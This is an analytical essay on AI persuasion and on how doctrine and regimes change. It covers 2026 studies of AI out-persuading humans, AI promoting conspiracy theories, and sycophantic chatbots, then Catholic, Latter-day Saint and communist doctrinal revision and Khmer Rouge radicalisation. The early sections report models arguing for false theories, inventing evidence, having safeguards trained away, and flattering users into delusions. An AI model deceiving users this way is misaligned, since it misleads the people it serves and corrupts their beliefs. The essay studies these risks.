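Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The first three covered ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the questions themselves and spent about eight hours preparing. Forty-three of the debaters tried again after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

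| Human persuader | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who started out opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the share they gave by 21 percentage points, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7.

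Most of the change in opinion did not last. When the researchers surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after one month. Belief in conspiracy theories, by contrast, had not recovered after two months. This may be because people who learn that a piece of evidence is false rarely hear a new defence of it, while newspapers and friends keep arguing about policy. A ruler's courtiers would presumably keep arguing for his doctrine too. Regular conversations with an AI might counteract them, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repetition to future research.

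### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The AI's advantage over humans seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

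The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number of claims. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up, with a correlation of 0.05 between the share of false claims and their sense that the persuader had lied. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. So *Just the facts* probably shows that people need apparent evidence before they change their minds, and an AI can supply that for a false conclusion too.

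Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person an AI that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o in the first three experiments. In the last, they used newer models from several companies and explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence.

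| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A method that moves people towards either side about equally well does not correct beliefs by itself. Suppose a share *t* of conversations argue for the truth and move belief *d* points towards it, while the rest move belief *b* points away. Beliefs improve on average only if *td* > (1 − *t*)*b*, or *t* > *b*/(*b* + *d*). For GPT-4o without safeguards, counting all the theories as false, *t* must exceed 13.6/25.7, or 53%. With the instruction to be accurate, the threshold falls to 29%.

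The truth did have some advantages. Without safeguards, GPT-4o moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. Arguing against a theory also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post online. When the AI later admitted that it had misled people and rebutted its own false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. But someone had to instruct the AI to make the correction, and it came right after the deception, before anyone had organized their life around the false belief.

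GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, mostly refused to promote the theories. When instructed to argue for them, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. So developers can build a model that resists orders to mislead. Requiring each claim to be accurate offers weaker protection, because the accurate version of GPT-4o could still raise belief a little by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

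### Flattery

An AI may also make beliefs worse without being instructed to mislead anyone. Researchers call a model that tends to tell users what they want to hear sycophantic. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations in which users and chatbots built up delusions together. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots said that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance, for example that an idea was worth billions of dollars. They sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. These are logs of conversations that went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary users have such experiences.

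*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a test of seven models in which a user kept repeating a false statement. The most resistant model agreed with the statement in 0.08% of its responses and the least resistant in 12.3%. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. A stubborn user may only need the model to agree once. If each response were independent, the least resistant model would have about a 73% chance (1 − 0.877¹⁰) of agreeing at least once in ten responses, and the most resistant would have a chance of less than 1%.

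*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that sycophantic chatbots can mislead even careful people. In its mathematical model, a user who updates perfectly on the evidence can still become confident of something false when the chatbot is sycophantic. Warning users about flattery makes this less common but probably does not eliminate it, and neither would stopping the chatbot from making things up.

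True statements can mislead a careful reasoner. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 60% chance that his farm policy is working, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Each favourable report from the provinces is twice as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't. His adviser passes on five favourable reports, all true, and withholds five unfavourable ones. If the ruler mistakes the five for a fair sample but otherwise reasons correctly, his odds rise to 1.5 × 2⁵ = 48 to 1, or 98%.

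People may not object to flattery when they receive it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, found that only about 0.26% of users worried that flattery was inflating people's self-importance. The problem may be rare, or people whose self-importance has grown may see nothing to complain about. Rulers have always had flatterers, but human flatterers eventually need something or get tired, and an AI system does not.

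### Values, faith and extremists

These experiments are mostly about factual beliefs and opinions on policy. They did not test whether people would give up something they refuse to trade, and the participants were members of the public, not of violent movements. So the results don't show whether an AI could change a sacred value, a religious faith or the mind of someone who has killed for a cause.

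The nearest evidence concerns prejudice. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports that these conversations reduce belief in theories that have been central to hatred of Jews for centuries. But hatred can persist after people give up the beliefs behind it, so weaker belief in a theory doesn't show whether the hatred has weakened too.

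Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance. The paper's title, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, suggests a limited effect. Deferring to advice is also different from seeing for oneself that a value is mistaken, so a person who gives up a cruel principle because an AI told him to may take it up again when another AI tells him something else.

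Even if an AI convinced someone of all the facts, that might not be enough, because people can accept a fact and refuse to act on it, as Tetlock's liberal students did with the insurance statistics. An AI might persuade a theocrat that apostates do no harm to society, but he might reply that harm was never his reason for punishing them.

### An adviser the ruler controls

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who would not choose to take part may respond differently. Participants also gave up very little by changing their minds about something like a cover-up, whereas a ruler who stops believing in his doctrine may have to admit that he killed people for nothing.

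In the 2024 experiments, people with more trust in AI and public institutions changed their minds more, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that trust in AI made people easier to persuade in either direction. A fanatical ruler, though, is unlikely to trust a model that foreigners or unbelievers have trained. He would more readily trust one that his own officials had trained, but they would have good reason to make it agree with him.

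Above all, participants could not choose or instruct the AI that argued with them, whereas a ruler could forbid his AI adviser to discuss religion, tell it to argue for his side, or replace it with one that flatters him. GPT-5.2 resisted such instructions, but they came only in a written prompt, and an owner could retrain the model. The experiments with GPT-4o used a version from which further training had removed virtually all the safeguards. A ruler who controlled the developers could probably have the same done to other models.

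A sincere fanatic could order his AI adviser to be strictly truthful and to treat scripture as true, and he would not think of this as asking for lies. The adviser could then give him accurate arguments from a premise that nobody may question. Preference idealization would run into the same problem.

One reason for hope is that even a fanatical ruler may want an honest adviser on practical matters, because he needs accurate information to win wars and feed his army. To explain a failed harvest, the adviser might have to tell him that the doctrine behind his farm policy was wrong. Doubt about one belief can also spread a little to others. In the first 2024 experiment, arguing about one conspiracy theory lowered belief in 15 common ones by about 3 points on average. But the ruler could use one AI system for harvests and another for doctrine, much as some governments now tolerate honest engineers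 while jailing honest historians.

Persuasive AI also gives the ruler a reason to be careful about whom he listens to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build these systems can decide which positions the systems argue for. An official who secretly altered the ruler's AI adviser might be able to change his policies, for better or worse. A ruler who understood this would guard his adviser closely and might treat any sudden change of mind as a sign of tampering, which would give him a plausible reason to reject the arguments most likely to correct him.

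A more informative experiment would let people with strong convictions choose between an AI that challenges them and one that agrees with them, and let them change the AI's instructions at any time. If many of them chose the AI that challenges them and kept it after it had begun to persuade them, that would be some evidence that a ruler might do the same.

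## How religious and ideological traditions revise doctrine they hold sacred

Churches and political parties have given up teachings they once enforced with prison or death, often while maintaining that they had been right all along. An AI adviser might therefore not have to convince a ruler that he had been wrong to get him to change his position.

A tradition that claims to teach revealed truth has good reason to avoid admitting a mistake. If its leaders say that God protects their teaching from error, and then admit that they taught something false for centuries, believers may wonder why they should trust the correction. Noonan (1993), in *Development in Moral Doctrine*, asks how someone could have gone to hell yesterday for doing what the Church calls virtuous today. After Catholic leaders accepted religious liberty in the 1960s, Christianity Today, in *Last in a Series*, wrote that such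 a radical change raised a serious question about the reliability of their teaching.

### Changing without admitting error

Leaders can keep a sacred text but change how they read it. From at least 1150 to 1550, the Catholic Church taught that seeking any profit on a loan was the mortal sin of usury. Popes based this partly on Christ's words, "Lend freely, hoping nothing thereby", which they took as a command. Later theologians read the same words as a description of exemplary conduct that Christians were not obliged to follow. Noonan identifies Domingo de Soto, a sixteenth-century Spaniard, as the first major theologian to challenge the old reading.

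Religious traditions can keep a rule but narrow it. Jesus forbade divorce, but St Paul allowed converts to remarry if an unbelieving spouse deserted them. In 1585 Pope Gregory XIII extended the exception to enslaved Africans in South America who had been torn from their spouses and could not know whether those spouses would have deserted them. In 1924 Pius XI dissolved the marriage of an unbaptized man in Montana and an Anglican woman so that he could marry a Catholic. Each pope could still teach that marriage was indissoluble, because he had only added an exception.

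A new revelation lets believers accept that a rule has changed without admitting that it was ever wrong, since God can give different commands at different times. In the Acts of the Apostles, Peter has a vision in which a voice tells him to eat animals that are unclean under Jewish law.

Or leaders may just stop enforcing a doctrine. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Catholic theologians accepted that governments might leave heretics alone for the sake of peace, but still held that in ideal circumstances the state should enforce orthodoxy. This is poor protection for heretics, because the doctrine would still justify acting against them if circumstances changed.

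The most ambitious technique is to call the change a *development*, meaning that the new teaching was present in the old one all along and took time to emerge.

### Newman's tests

John Henry Newman, an English theologian, worked out the best-known theory of development in the 1840s, shortly before he became a Catholic. Protestants accused the Catholic Church of corrupting the original faith, so he needed a way to distinguish growth from corruption. Newman's *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions* proposes seven signs of a true development:

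1. It preserves the basic type, as an adult animal has the same make as it had at birth.
2. The principles behind the doctrine stay the same.
3. It can absorb new material without losing its character.
4. It follows logically from what came before, even if nobody reasoned it out at the time.
5. Hints of it appeared early on.
6. It adds to earlier teaching and protects it, without reversing it.
7. It stays vigorous for a long time.

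Newman first called these "tests" and later, more cautiously, "notes". According to *Development of Doctrine*, from the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, none of them is conclusive.

Newman knew that a fundamental change could look small. When Augustus turned the Roman Republic into an empire, he kept the old offices and held them himself. A modern dictator could likewise change how a country is governed while keeping its constitution word for word.

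The tests also don't show whether a change is good. Newman deplored the unbelieving philosophy of nineteenth-century Germany, but he thought Luther's creed had turned into it by such orderly steps that it was a "faithful development of the original idea". Almost any change also preserves some principle if one describes it vaguely enough. Christians have, for example, defended both slavery and its abolition while professing to love their neighbours.

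### Noonan's challenge

The sixth test is the strictest, because Newman says that a development which contradicts and reverses earlier doctrine is certainly corrupt. Noonan, an American judge and historian, thinks the Church has reversed itself on major moral questions. In each case, he argues, one principle displaced another that had seemed decisive:

| Subject | Old principle | Principle that displaced it |
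|---|---|---|
| Usury | A loan gives no right to profit | Moral judgement should focus on the lender, not the loan |
| Marriage | All marriages are indissoluble | Preserving faith matters more than preserving a human relationship |
| Slavery | War gives a right to enslave, and owners also own their slaves' children | In Christ there is "neither free nor slave" |
| Religious liberty | Error has no rights, and force may keep people faithful | Faith must be free |

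All four new principles were already part of Christian teaching. A tradition with many principles can therefore overturn one by appealing to another, which is harder in a movement whose members recognise only one principle.

Noonan's evidence is strongest on slavery. Catholic moralists taught that owners should treat slaves humanely and that freeing them was good, but not that owning them was a sin. The Jesuits of Maryland owned slaves. In 1866 the Holy Office, the Vatican body responsible for doctrine, ruled that buying and selling slaves was not contrary to natural law. Leo XIII did not attack slavery itself until 1890, after Protestants, French revolutionaries and governments had largely brought about its abolition.

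In *Development or Reversal?*, a First Things review of a later book by Noonan, Cardinal Avery Dulles denies that any of this amounts to a reversal. He points out that popes had condemned the enslavement of conquered peoples since 1435 and that none had condemned slavery as such. He agrees that slavery which strips people of all their rights is always wrong, but holds that milder forms of servitude need not be. John Paul II included slavery in a list of intrinsically evil acts in 1993, but Dulles suspects the pope would have accepted some qualifications if pressed. Dulles therefore has to defend part of the old view in order to deny that the Church was ever wrong.

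His case is better on usury. Medieval lenders often exploited the desperate, while later lenders financed trade and gave up other investments to do so. The Church still condemns extortionate interest. But the old doctrine forbade people even to hope for a profit on a loan, and a church council ordered that those who stubbornly denied that usury was a sin be punished as heretics.

### Religious liberty from 1864 to 1965

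In *The Syllabus of Errors*, Pius IX rejected 80 propositions. They included the claims that everyone is free to profess whatever religion reason leads him to consider true, that the Church has no power to use force, and that some Catholic countries had been wise to let immigrants worship publicly in their own way.

A century later, the Second Vatican Council's *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965) declared that every person has a right to religious freedom. Under the declaration, nobody may force people to act against their beliefs or stop them from practising their religion, in private or in public, as long as they respect public order.

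The bishops at the Second Vatican Council argued for two years before approving the declaration on religious freedom by 2,308 votes to 70. Murray (1966), in *Religious Freedom*, counts about 120 speeches, 600 written submissions and more than 2,000 suggested corrections. Murray, an American Jesuit whose ideas shaped the declaration, thought that many opponents objected less to religious freedom than to the idea that doctrine develops. Bishop Émile De Smedt, who presented the text, assured them that it did not affirm a right to error.

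Dulles defends continuity again in First Things' *Religious Freedom* by reading Pius's propositions in their original settings. When Pius rejected the separation of Church and state, for example, he was responding to a government in what is now Colombia that had confiscated seminaries and claimed the right to appoint bishops. When he rejected the freedom to choose a religion by the light of reason, he meant reason that takes no account of God. The Council did not endorse either of the things Pius was rejecting. It also said that it left untouched the traditional doctrine that people and societies have a duty towards the true religion. On this reading, the Council granted only a right not to be coerced, which does not contradict the popes' condemnation of a right to be wrong.

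Pope Benedict XVI similarly argued in an address (Vatican, 2005) that principles last, while decisions about particular circumstances can change. He conceded that the Second Vatican Council had "reviewed or even corrected" some historical decisions, but said the discontinuity was only apparent.

Noonan replies that the Church had taught coercion as well as practising it. Thomas Aquinas, its most influential theologian, compared heretics to counterfeiters, whom the state put to death. According to Noonan, for more than 1,200 years no theologian taught that people could give up the faith without physical consequences. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, who led the opposition at the Council, agreed that the declaration contradicted earlier popes, but he concluded that the Council, not the popes, was wrong. His movement ended in schism.

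The declaration admits that Christians have at times acted in ways "hardly in accord with the spirit of the Gospel", but adds that the Church has always taught that nobody should be coerced into faith. This is roughly true of people who had never been Christians, whom the Church in theory always left free to refuse baptism. The declaration omits heretics, whom the Church taught rulers to punish for leaving the faith.

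The Church does seem to have reversed its doctrine on the question that mattered most to those heretics. The condemnation of public worship by immigrants, though it comes from the same address about Colombia, is also hard to reconcile with the Council's teaching that public worship is a right. Dulles is right that the Council kept the duty to seek the true religion, so the Church changed its doctrine about coercion but kept its basic values.

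The claim of continuity may still have made the change possible, since it let bishops who would never have voted to correct earlier popes develop their teaching instead. They voted before anyone had explained how the development worked. In the interview *Religious Liberty and Development of Doctrine*, Murray says that this is not yet entirely clear and that De Smedt had left it for theologians to work out after the Council. Open regret came later, when John Paul II asked forgiveness for the persecution of dissenters and minorities.

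### Two Latter-day Saint revelations

Members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, often called Mormons, regard the church's president as a living prophet, which makes change easier to announce. Church leaders had taught since the 1850s that God commanded some men to marry several wives. The US government responded by imprisoning husbands, dissolving the church as a legal corporation and seizing its property. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure in May 1890. That September, the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, issued a manifesto advising members to obey the marriage laws.

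The timing suggests that outside pressure was decisive. Woodruff himself later said that God had shown him what would happen if plural marriage continued, including the loss of the temples and the imprisonment of the leaders. He may have sincerely believed this, so both pressure and conviction could explain his decision. But some leaders secretly approved new plural marriages until the early 1900s, so at first the church had changed its public policy more than its beliefs. The revelation on plural marriage remains in the church's scriptures, but several generations later most members regard monogamy as God's normal standard, which suggests that sincere belief can follow a forced change of policy.

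In 1978 the church ended its ban on men of Black African descent holding the priesthood, which was open to almost all other male members. Outside pressure was much weaker this time. Some universities had refused to play against the church's sports teams around 1970, but those protests had faded, and no government was threatening to seize temples. But the church was growing in Brazil, where many converts could not tell whether they had African ancestors, and it was about to open a temple in São Paulo. Historians had also shown that Black men held the priesthood under the church's founder, Joseph Smith. President Spencer Kimball prayed about the ban for months and consulted the other leaders before announcing a revelation.

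Internal conviction therefore probably mattered more in 1978 than in 1890, although it coincided with the church's interests abroad. Bruce McConkie, an apostle who had defended the ban, soon told members to forget anything he and earlier leaders had said that contradicted the new revelation, explaining that they had spoken with limited understanding. In 2013 the church disavowed its old explanations for the ban. Neither statement said plainly that the ban itself had been a mistake.

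### New chronology and new conditions

Jehovah's Witnesses can change their teaching without a new revelation by saying that they now understand the old one better. Chryssides argues that they changed their dates for the last days more because of new readings of biblical chronology, such as the system they adopted in 1935, than because predictions failed. The two causes are hard to separate. The Witnesses long taught that some of the generation alive in 1914 would live to see the end. By the 1990s few of that generation were left, which gave their leaders a pressing reason to reconsider the word "generation". They redefined it in 1995 and later extended it to people whose lives overlapped with those of the first group. Members call such changes "new light", so accepting the latest version becomes a sign of loyalty.

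Soviet communists similarly revised their theory of war. Lenin had taught that imperialism makes war inevitable, and Stalin was still defending a version of this in 1952. After Stalin's death in 1953, Georgy Malenkov, then head of the government, warned that a nuclear war could destroy world civilization. Doctrine held that only capitalism would perish, so party rivals attacked him, and he backed down.

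In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, one of those rivals, told a party congress that war was no longer inevitable. He said that Lenin's thesis had been correct when imperialism covered the world and the forces opposed to war were weak, but that the socialist countries were now strong enough to prevent war. Dulles makes the same argument about Pius IX, that the teaching was right for its time and the times have changed. Malenkov's experience suggests that a movement may punish someone for a heresy and then adopt it two years later, once a leader with enough authority finds an orthodox way to say it. Chinese communists rejected the new version and accused Khrushchev of betraying Lenin.

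### A doctrine that has not changed

Three years after the declaration on religious freedom, Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the ban on artificial contraception, although most members of his advisory commission wanted to relax it. The minority argued that the Church could not have been wrong for so long about something so serious, and that changing now would seem to concede that the Holy Spirit had favoured the Protestants, who had begun to accept contraception in 1930. So a doctrine can be harder to revise when the change would look like giving in to a rival community.

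Paul VI could have revised the ban on contraception using several of the techniques that had worked elsewhere. One reason he did not may be that the Church had condemned contraception firmly and recently, so he could not easily argue that the conditions behind the teaching had disappeared. No government was threatening the Church over the ban either. Since then, many Catholics have ignored it without leaving the Church, which probably reduces the pressure to revise it. Dulles notes that some theologians cite the change on religious freedom as a sign that the Church may also drop the ban. This gives defenders of the ban another reason to deny that the Church has ever reversed itself.

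### What a ruler without rivals would lack

A ruler whom nobody can challenge would have more authority to interpret doctrine than any pope. He could announce a new revelation or redefine a word, and no dissenter could lead followers away as Lefebvre did. He could change doctrine whenever he wanted, without having to win over colleagues as Kimball and Khrushchev did.

But a ruler without rivals might have little reason to want doctrine revised. The US government threatened Woodruff's church with ruin. Catholic theologians learned from the success of religious freedom in America and from what Noonan calls "the terrible dictatorships of the 20th century". Bankers who were otherwise decent Christians helped persuade moralists that lending at interest was acceptable. A ruler without rivals would face no such threats, and he could close any bank or church whose success embarrassed him.

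A religious authority outside a dictator's control can sometimes lead him to change policy. Francisco Franco's government in Spain claimed to follow Catholic teaching, but its restrictions on Protestants conflicted with the Second Vatican Council's declaration on religious freedom. In 1967 it passed a law that gave Protestants more freedom. Franco had no power to change Catholic doctrine, whereas a ruler who also headed his own religion or party could have kept both the old doctrine and the old law.

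Most of these changes came after the people who had committed their lives to the old doctrine had died, or at least lost control. Murray's superiors stopped him from writing about Church and state in the 1950s, and the Church took up his ideas only after a new pope called the Council. If a ruler lived indefinitely, or chose successors for their loyalty to his doctrine, the passage of time would help less than it helped the churches, and a thousand years might pass without anyone like Murray having his ideas reconsidered.

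Power can also make doctrine crueller. Augustine at first opposed forcing heretics back into the Church. He changed his mind in the early fifth century, when Christian emperors were using force against them and he thought he saw it working. He supported his new view with the line "compel them to come in", from Jesus's parable about a man inviting guests to dinner.

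## Why some revolutionary regimes grew more extreme after taking power

Augustine came to accept the coercion of heretics over a number of years. The Khmer Rouge, the communists who ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, radicalized much faster. They began by driving everyone out of the cities, and in less than four years they had executed most of the regional leaders who had won the civil war for them. In a *radicalization spiral*, each extreme step creates pressure for a more extreme one. Where such a spiral is possible, how a ruler behaves on taking power is a poor guide to how open he will be to correction later.

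### The cities and the currency

Pol Pot, the Khmer Rouge leader, was a former schoolteacher who had become a communist while studying in Paris. On 17 April 1975 his soldiers captured the capital, Phnom Penh, and ordered its people to leave. Chandler (2008) writes in *Beneath a Beautiful Piece of Cloth* that the city was empty in less than a week. The soldiers drove more than two million people out of Phnom Penh and the other towns, and perhaps 20,000 died on the way to the countryside.

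Pol Pot told Westerners that the evacuation of Phnom Penh was unplanned, that food was running out, and that American agents were about to attack. Short (2004) argues in *Pol Pot* that there was enough food, that feeding people on the march was harder than feeding them at home, and that the leaders had decided on the evacuation the previous October. According to an internal party document, the leaders wanted to protect their soldiers from the corruption of city life and to prevent a "peaceful evolution" that might weaken the revolution from within. So one purpose of their first extreme step was to stop their own movement from becoming more moderate.

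The Khmer Rouge leaders had originally meant to abolish money only temporarily. China had printed banknotes for them, they had appointed a head of the national bank, and in September 1975 they tried out the notes in one region. But Mok, who commanded the South-West, argued that barter would prevent corruption and make life harder for enemy agents. This convinced Pol Pot, who told the party's Central Committee that money would revive the desire for private property and create a privileged class, as he thought had happened in the Soviet Union. On 19 September the committee decided not to issue the currency.

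These men could evidently be persuaded to change their minds, at least by the argument that their plans were not pure enough. Similarly, in the spring of 1976 they agreed to let a few intellectuals work in factories, which badly needed their skills, but by September they had withdrawn them all as possible infiltrators.

Life was already harsh in 1975, though the worst came later. According to Chandler, most areas had enough to eat that year and there were relatively few executions after the first weeks, but Short describes shortages of food and medicine among the deportees by August.

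### Three tons per hectare

In 1976 the leaders drafted a Four-Year Plan. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced Labor and Collectivization*, the plan aimed for an average yield of three tons of rice per hectare and, in effect, an extra harvest each year. The average yield before the revolution had been about one ton.

Experimental farms had produced three or four tons, so Short does not think the figure was totally unreasonable as a distant goal. But reaching it would have required huge amounts of chemical fertiliser, and Pol Pot proposed to use manure, earth from anthills and bat droppings instead. The civil war had also killed farmers and draught animals and damaged the irrigation works. Some outsiders still found parts of the programme sensible. Short notes that Chandler wrote in 1976 that "autarky makes sense". Chandler says he changed his mind about the regime in 1977,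 after reading a book based on interviews with refugees.

The leaders shelved the plan before it took effect, but the slogan of three tons per hectare had already spread through the country. Many local officials were afraid to admit to low yields, so they claimed to have met the target, and the state then set its levies accordingly. Suppose a village grows one ton per hectare and the state takes 30% of whatever the village chief reports (the percentage is only for illustration):

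| Reported yield, tons per hectare | Taken by the state | Left for the village |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A village chief who lies is safe for a year, while the village starves. Hungry people grow less rice, so he has to tell a bigger lie the next year.

Other policies made the hunger worse. By the end of 1975 the regime had moved more than a million deportees again, most of them to the north-west. They arrived too late to plant rice but still needed a share of the harvest. Officials later banned foraging, because some people might find more food than others, and let fallen fruit rot. *Justice and Starvation in Cambodia* describes at least two little girls in one family who ate dirt before they died. Cadres searched the houses in their village every three days for rice, cooking pots and other forbidden goods.

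### Looking for microbes

Late in 1976 Pol Pot learned that Cambodia's north-west was missing its targets and that thousands of people there were starving. He visited early the next year and talked about purifying the party. The party soon purged the region's officials, who confessed under torture to destroying rice fields and starving people on purpose.

Pol Pot therefore had much of the information he needed. Short says that he also received detailed weekly reports from the regions and certainly knew of severe hunger in some of them. But he assumed that the policy was correct and the people were willing, so he mistakenly concluded that only sabotage could explain the shortage. Leland Jensen's sect and others that survived a failed prophecy made similar excuses, but Pol Pot's regime also had prisons where it could force people to supply evidence for its explanation.

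The purges had started before the news arrived from the north-west. In April 1976 the Khmer Rouge leaders interpreted a few signs of discontent among soldiers in the capital as an attempted coup, and arrested hundreds of men from eastern units that had once fought alongside the Vietnamese. They turned a disused high school into a secret interrogation centre, code-named S-21. Mao died in September, and China's new leaders then arrested his most radical allies. Pol Pot and his colleagues could no longer be sure of China's support, and they feared that unknown members of their own party might turn to Vietnam.

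In December Pol Pot told party officials that there was "a sickness in the Party", caused by microbes that nobody had yet located. He said that "certain people" were plotting but did not name them, so everyone in the audience had reason to worry. Two men who had probably been there, Koy Thuon and Touch Phoeun, were in S-21 within weeks. Their interrogators made them describe imaginary CIA networks of colleagues, former students and relatives, and over the next few months the regime arrested and killed hundreds of the people they named.

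A purge that works through confessions can grow very quickly. If each confession leads to an average of two new arrests, a single prisoner leads to 16,382 further arrests in 13 rounds. If the average is 0.9, he leads to only nine on average before the chain dies out. Interrogators who act on slightly more of the names they hear can therefore turn a small purge into one that spreads through the party.

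Chandler estimates that at least 15,000 people entered S-21, and almost none survived. In 2010 the United Nations-backed tribunal in Phnom Penh found that at least 12,272 had died there. Most prisoners were young soldiers and factory workers whose superiors had fallen under suspicion. By the end of 1978 the regime had also executed five of the seven regional secretaries who had stood beside Pol Pot at a rally in July 1975, including Koy Thuon, who had supported Mok's argument against money. A sixth, So Phim, had killed himself to avoid arrest, which left only Mok.

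### The war with Vietnam

In 1977 Khmer Rouge troops crossed into Vietnam several times and massacred hundreds of civilians. Chandler thinks eastern commanders probably ordered some of these raids to prove they were not pro-Vietnamese. If so, the search for traitors helped start a war with a much stronger country.

In December 1977 Vietnam sent 50,000 soldiers into Cambodia as a warning and withdrew them in early January. Pol Pot mistook the withdrawal for a victory. He congratulated his commanders in the area and then had them secretly killed. The regime then purged the whole east, whose people, according to a slogan, had Cambodian bodies and Vietnamese heads. In April 1978 the S-21 prison received so many prisoners that it had to turn trucks away.

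A month later Phnom Penh radio announced that each Cambodian must kill 30 Vietnamese. At that rate, two million soldiers could kill 60 million people, more than the 50 million who lived in Vietnam, and six million Cambodians would still be alive. The historian Ben Kiernan, whom Chandler cites, sees the broadcast as a clear sign of genocidal intent, but Chandler doubts that it shows what the regime intended from the start. In 2018 the tribunal convicted two surviving leaders of genocide against the Vietnamese.

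Estimates of deaths under the Khmer Rouge range from about 1.2 million to 2.2 million. Chandler gives 1.5 to 2 million, or between a fifth and a quarter of the population. Historians disagree about how many of these people were executed. Chandler's figures imply roughly 280,000, while others think the number was much higher. Short attributes about a million deaths to malnutrition and related illness, so more people may have died because of the rice targets than in the purges.

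### Paris and Lushan

The Jacobins, the radical party of the French Revolution, also grew more extreme in power. In 1793 France was fighting most of its neighbours as well as rebels at home, and the elected Convention gave sweeping powers to a Committee of Public Safety, whose best-known member was Maximilien Robespierre. Revolutionary courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death during the Terror. In the spring of 1794 the committee destroyed a faction that wanted more terror and then, within days, another that wanted less. A law passed in June deprived defendants of counsel, and the Paris court executed more people in the next seven weeks than in the whole of the previous year.

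China's leaders had an early chance to stop growing more extreme. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, which forced peasants into huge communes and had them make steel in their backyards. He had already begun to rein in its excesses when party leaders met at Lushan in July 1959. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, then sent him a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements but blamed some of its errors on "petty-bourgeois fanaticism".

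Mao circulated Peng's letter, treated it as an attack on his leadership, and threatened to raise a new army if the existing one sided with Peng. The other leaders abandoned Peng, who lost his post. The party then condemned more than three million people in a campaign against "right opportunists", and officials revived the policies that Mao had been moderating. The famine peaked the following year. Short puts the deaths at 20 million, and Althaus and colleagues at about 30 million.

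### How one step led to the next

The Khmer Rouge are the clearest example of leaders who blamed their failures on enemies. After each failure they found new suspects, whose confessions seemed to confirm that the policy had been right. The purges also removed experienced administrators, which presumably caused more failures. Chandler compares this with the Soviet Union in the 1930s, where Stalin also blamed those he had appointed to carry out his policies.

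Competition to appear pure depends on which mistakes bring punishment. According to Short, every Khmer Rouge soldier and village chief knew that he would suffer for being too lenient with enemies but not for being too zealous. Suppose an official thinks that a suspect is guilty with probability *p*. He faces a penalty *L* if he spares an enemy and a penalty *F* if he arrests an innocent person. If he only wants to minimise his own expected punishment, he makes the arrest when

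*pL* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *L*).

An official who faces equal penalties for condemning an innocent person and sparing a guilty one has reason to condemn a suspect only if he thinks the suspect is more likely guilty than innocent. If there is no penalty for condemning the innocent, any suspicion is enough, even if he is a kind man who privately doubts the doctrine. Chinese officials faced similar incentives after the 1959 Lushan Conference, since moderation had become a sign of disloyalty. Revolutionary France fits less well, because the Committee of Public Safety also executed people for being too extreme.

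Lushan is the best evidence for what happens when leaders lose honest information. Peng was a senior marshal who had known Mao for thirty years, and he wrote to him privately and politely. After that letter led to his fall, no sensible provincial official would report a bad harvest. In Cambodia, the false reports of three tons per hectare did great harm, but ignorance explains less there than in China, because Pol Pot knew about the hunger and ignored advice from people he admired. In June 1975 Mao told Pol Pot that he had certainly made mistakes and should correct them, but used so many allusions that Pol Pot may have missed the point. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, was blunter. From his hospital bed he warned Khieu Samphan, another Khmer Rouge leader, not to repeat China's errors, but Khieu Samphan only smiled politely.

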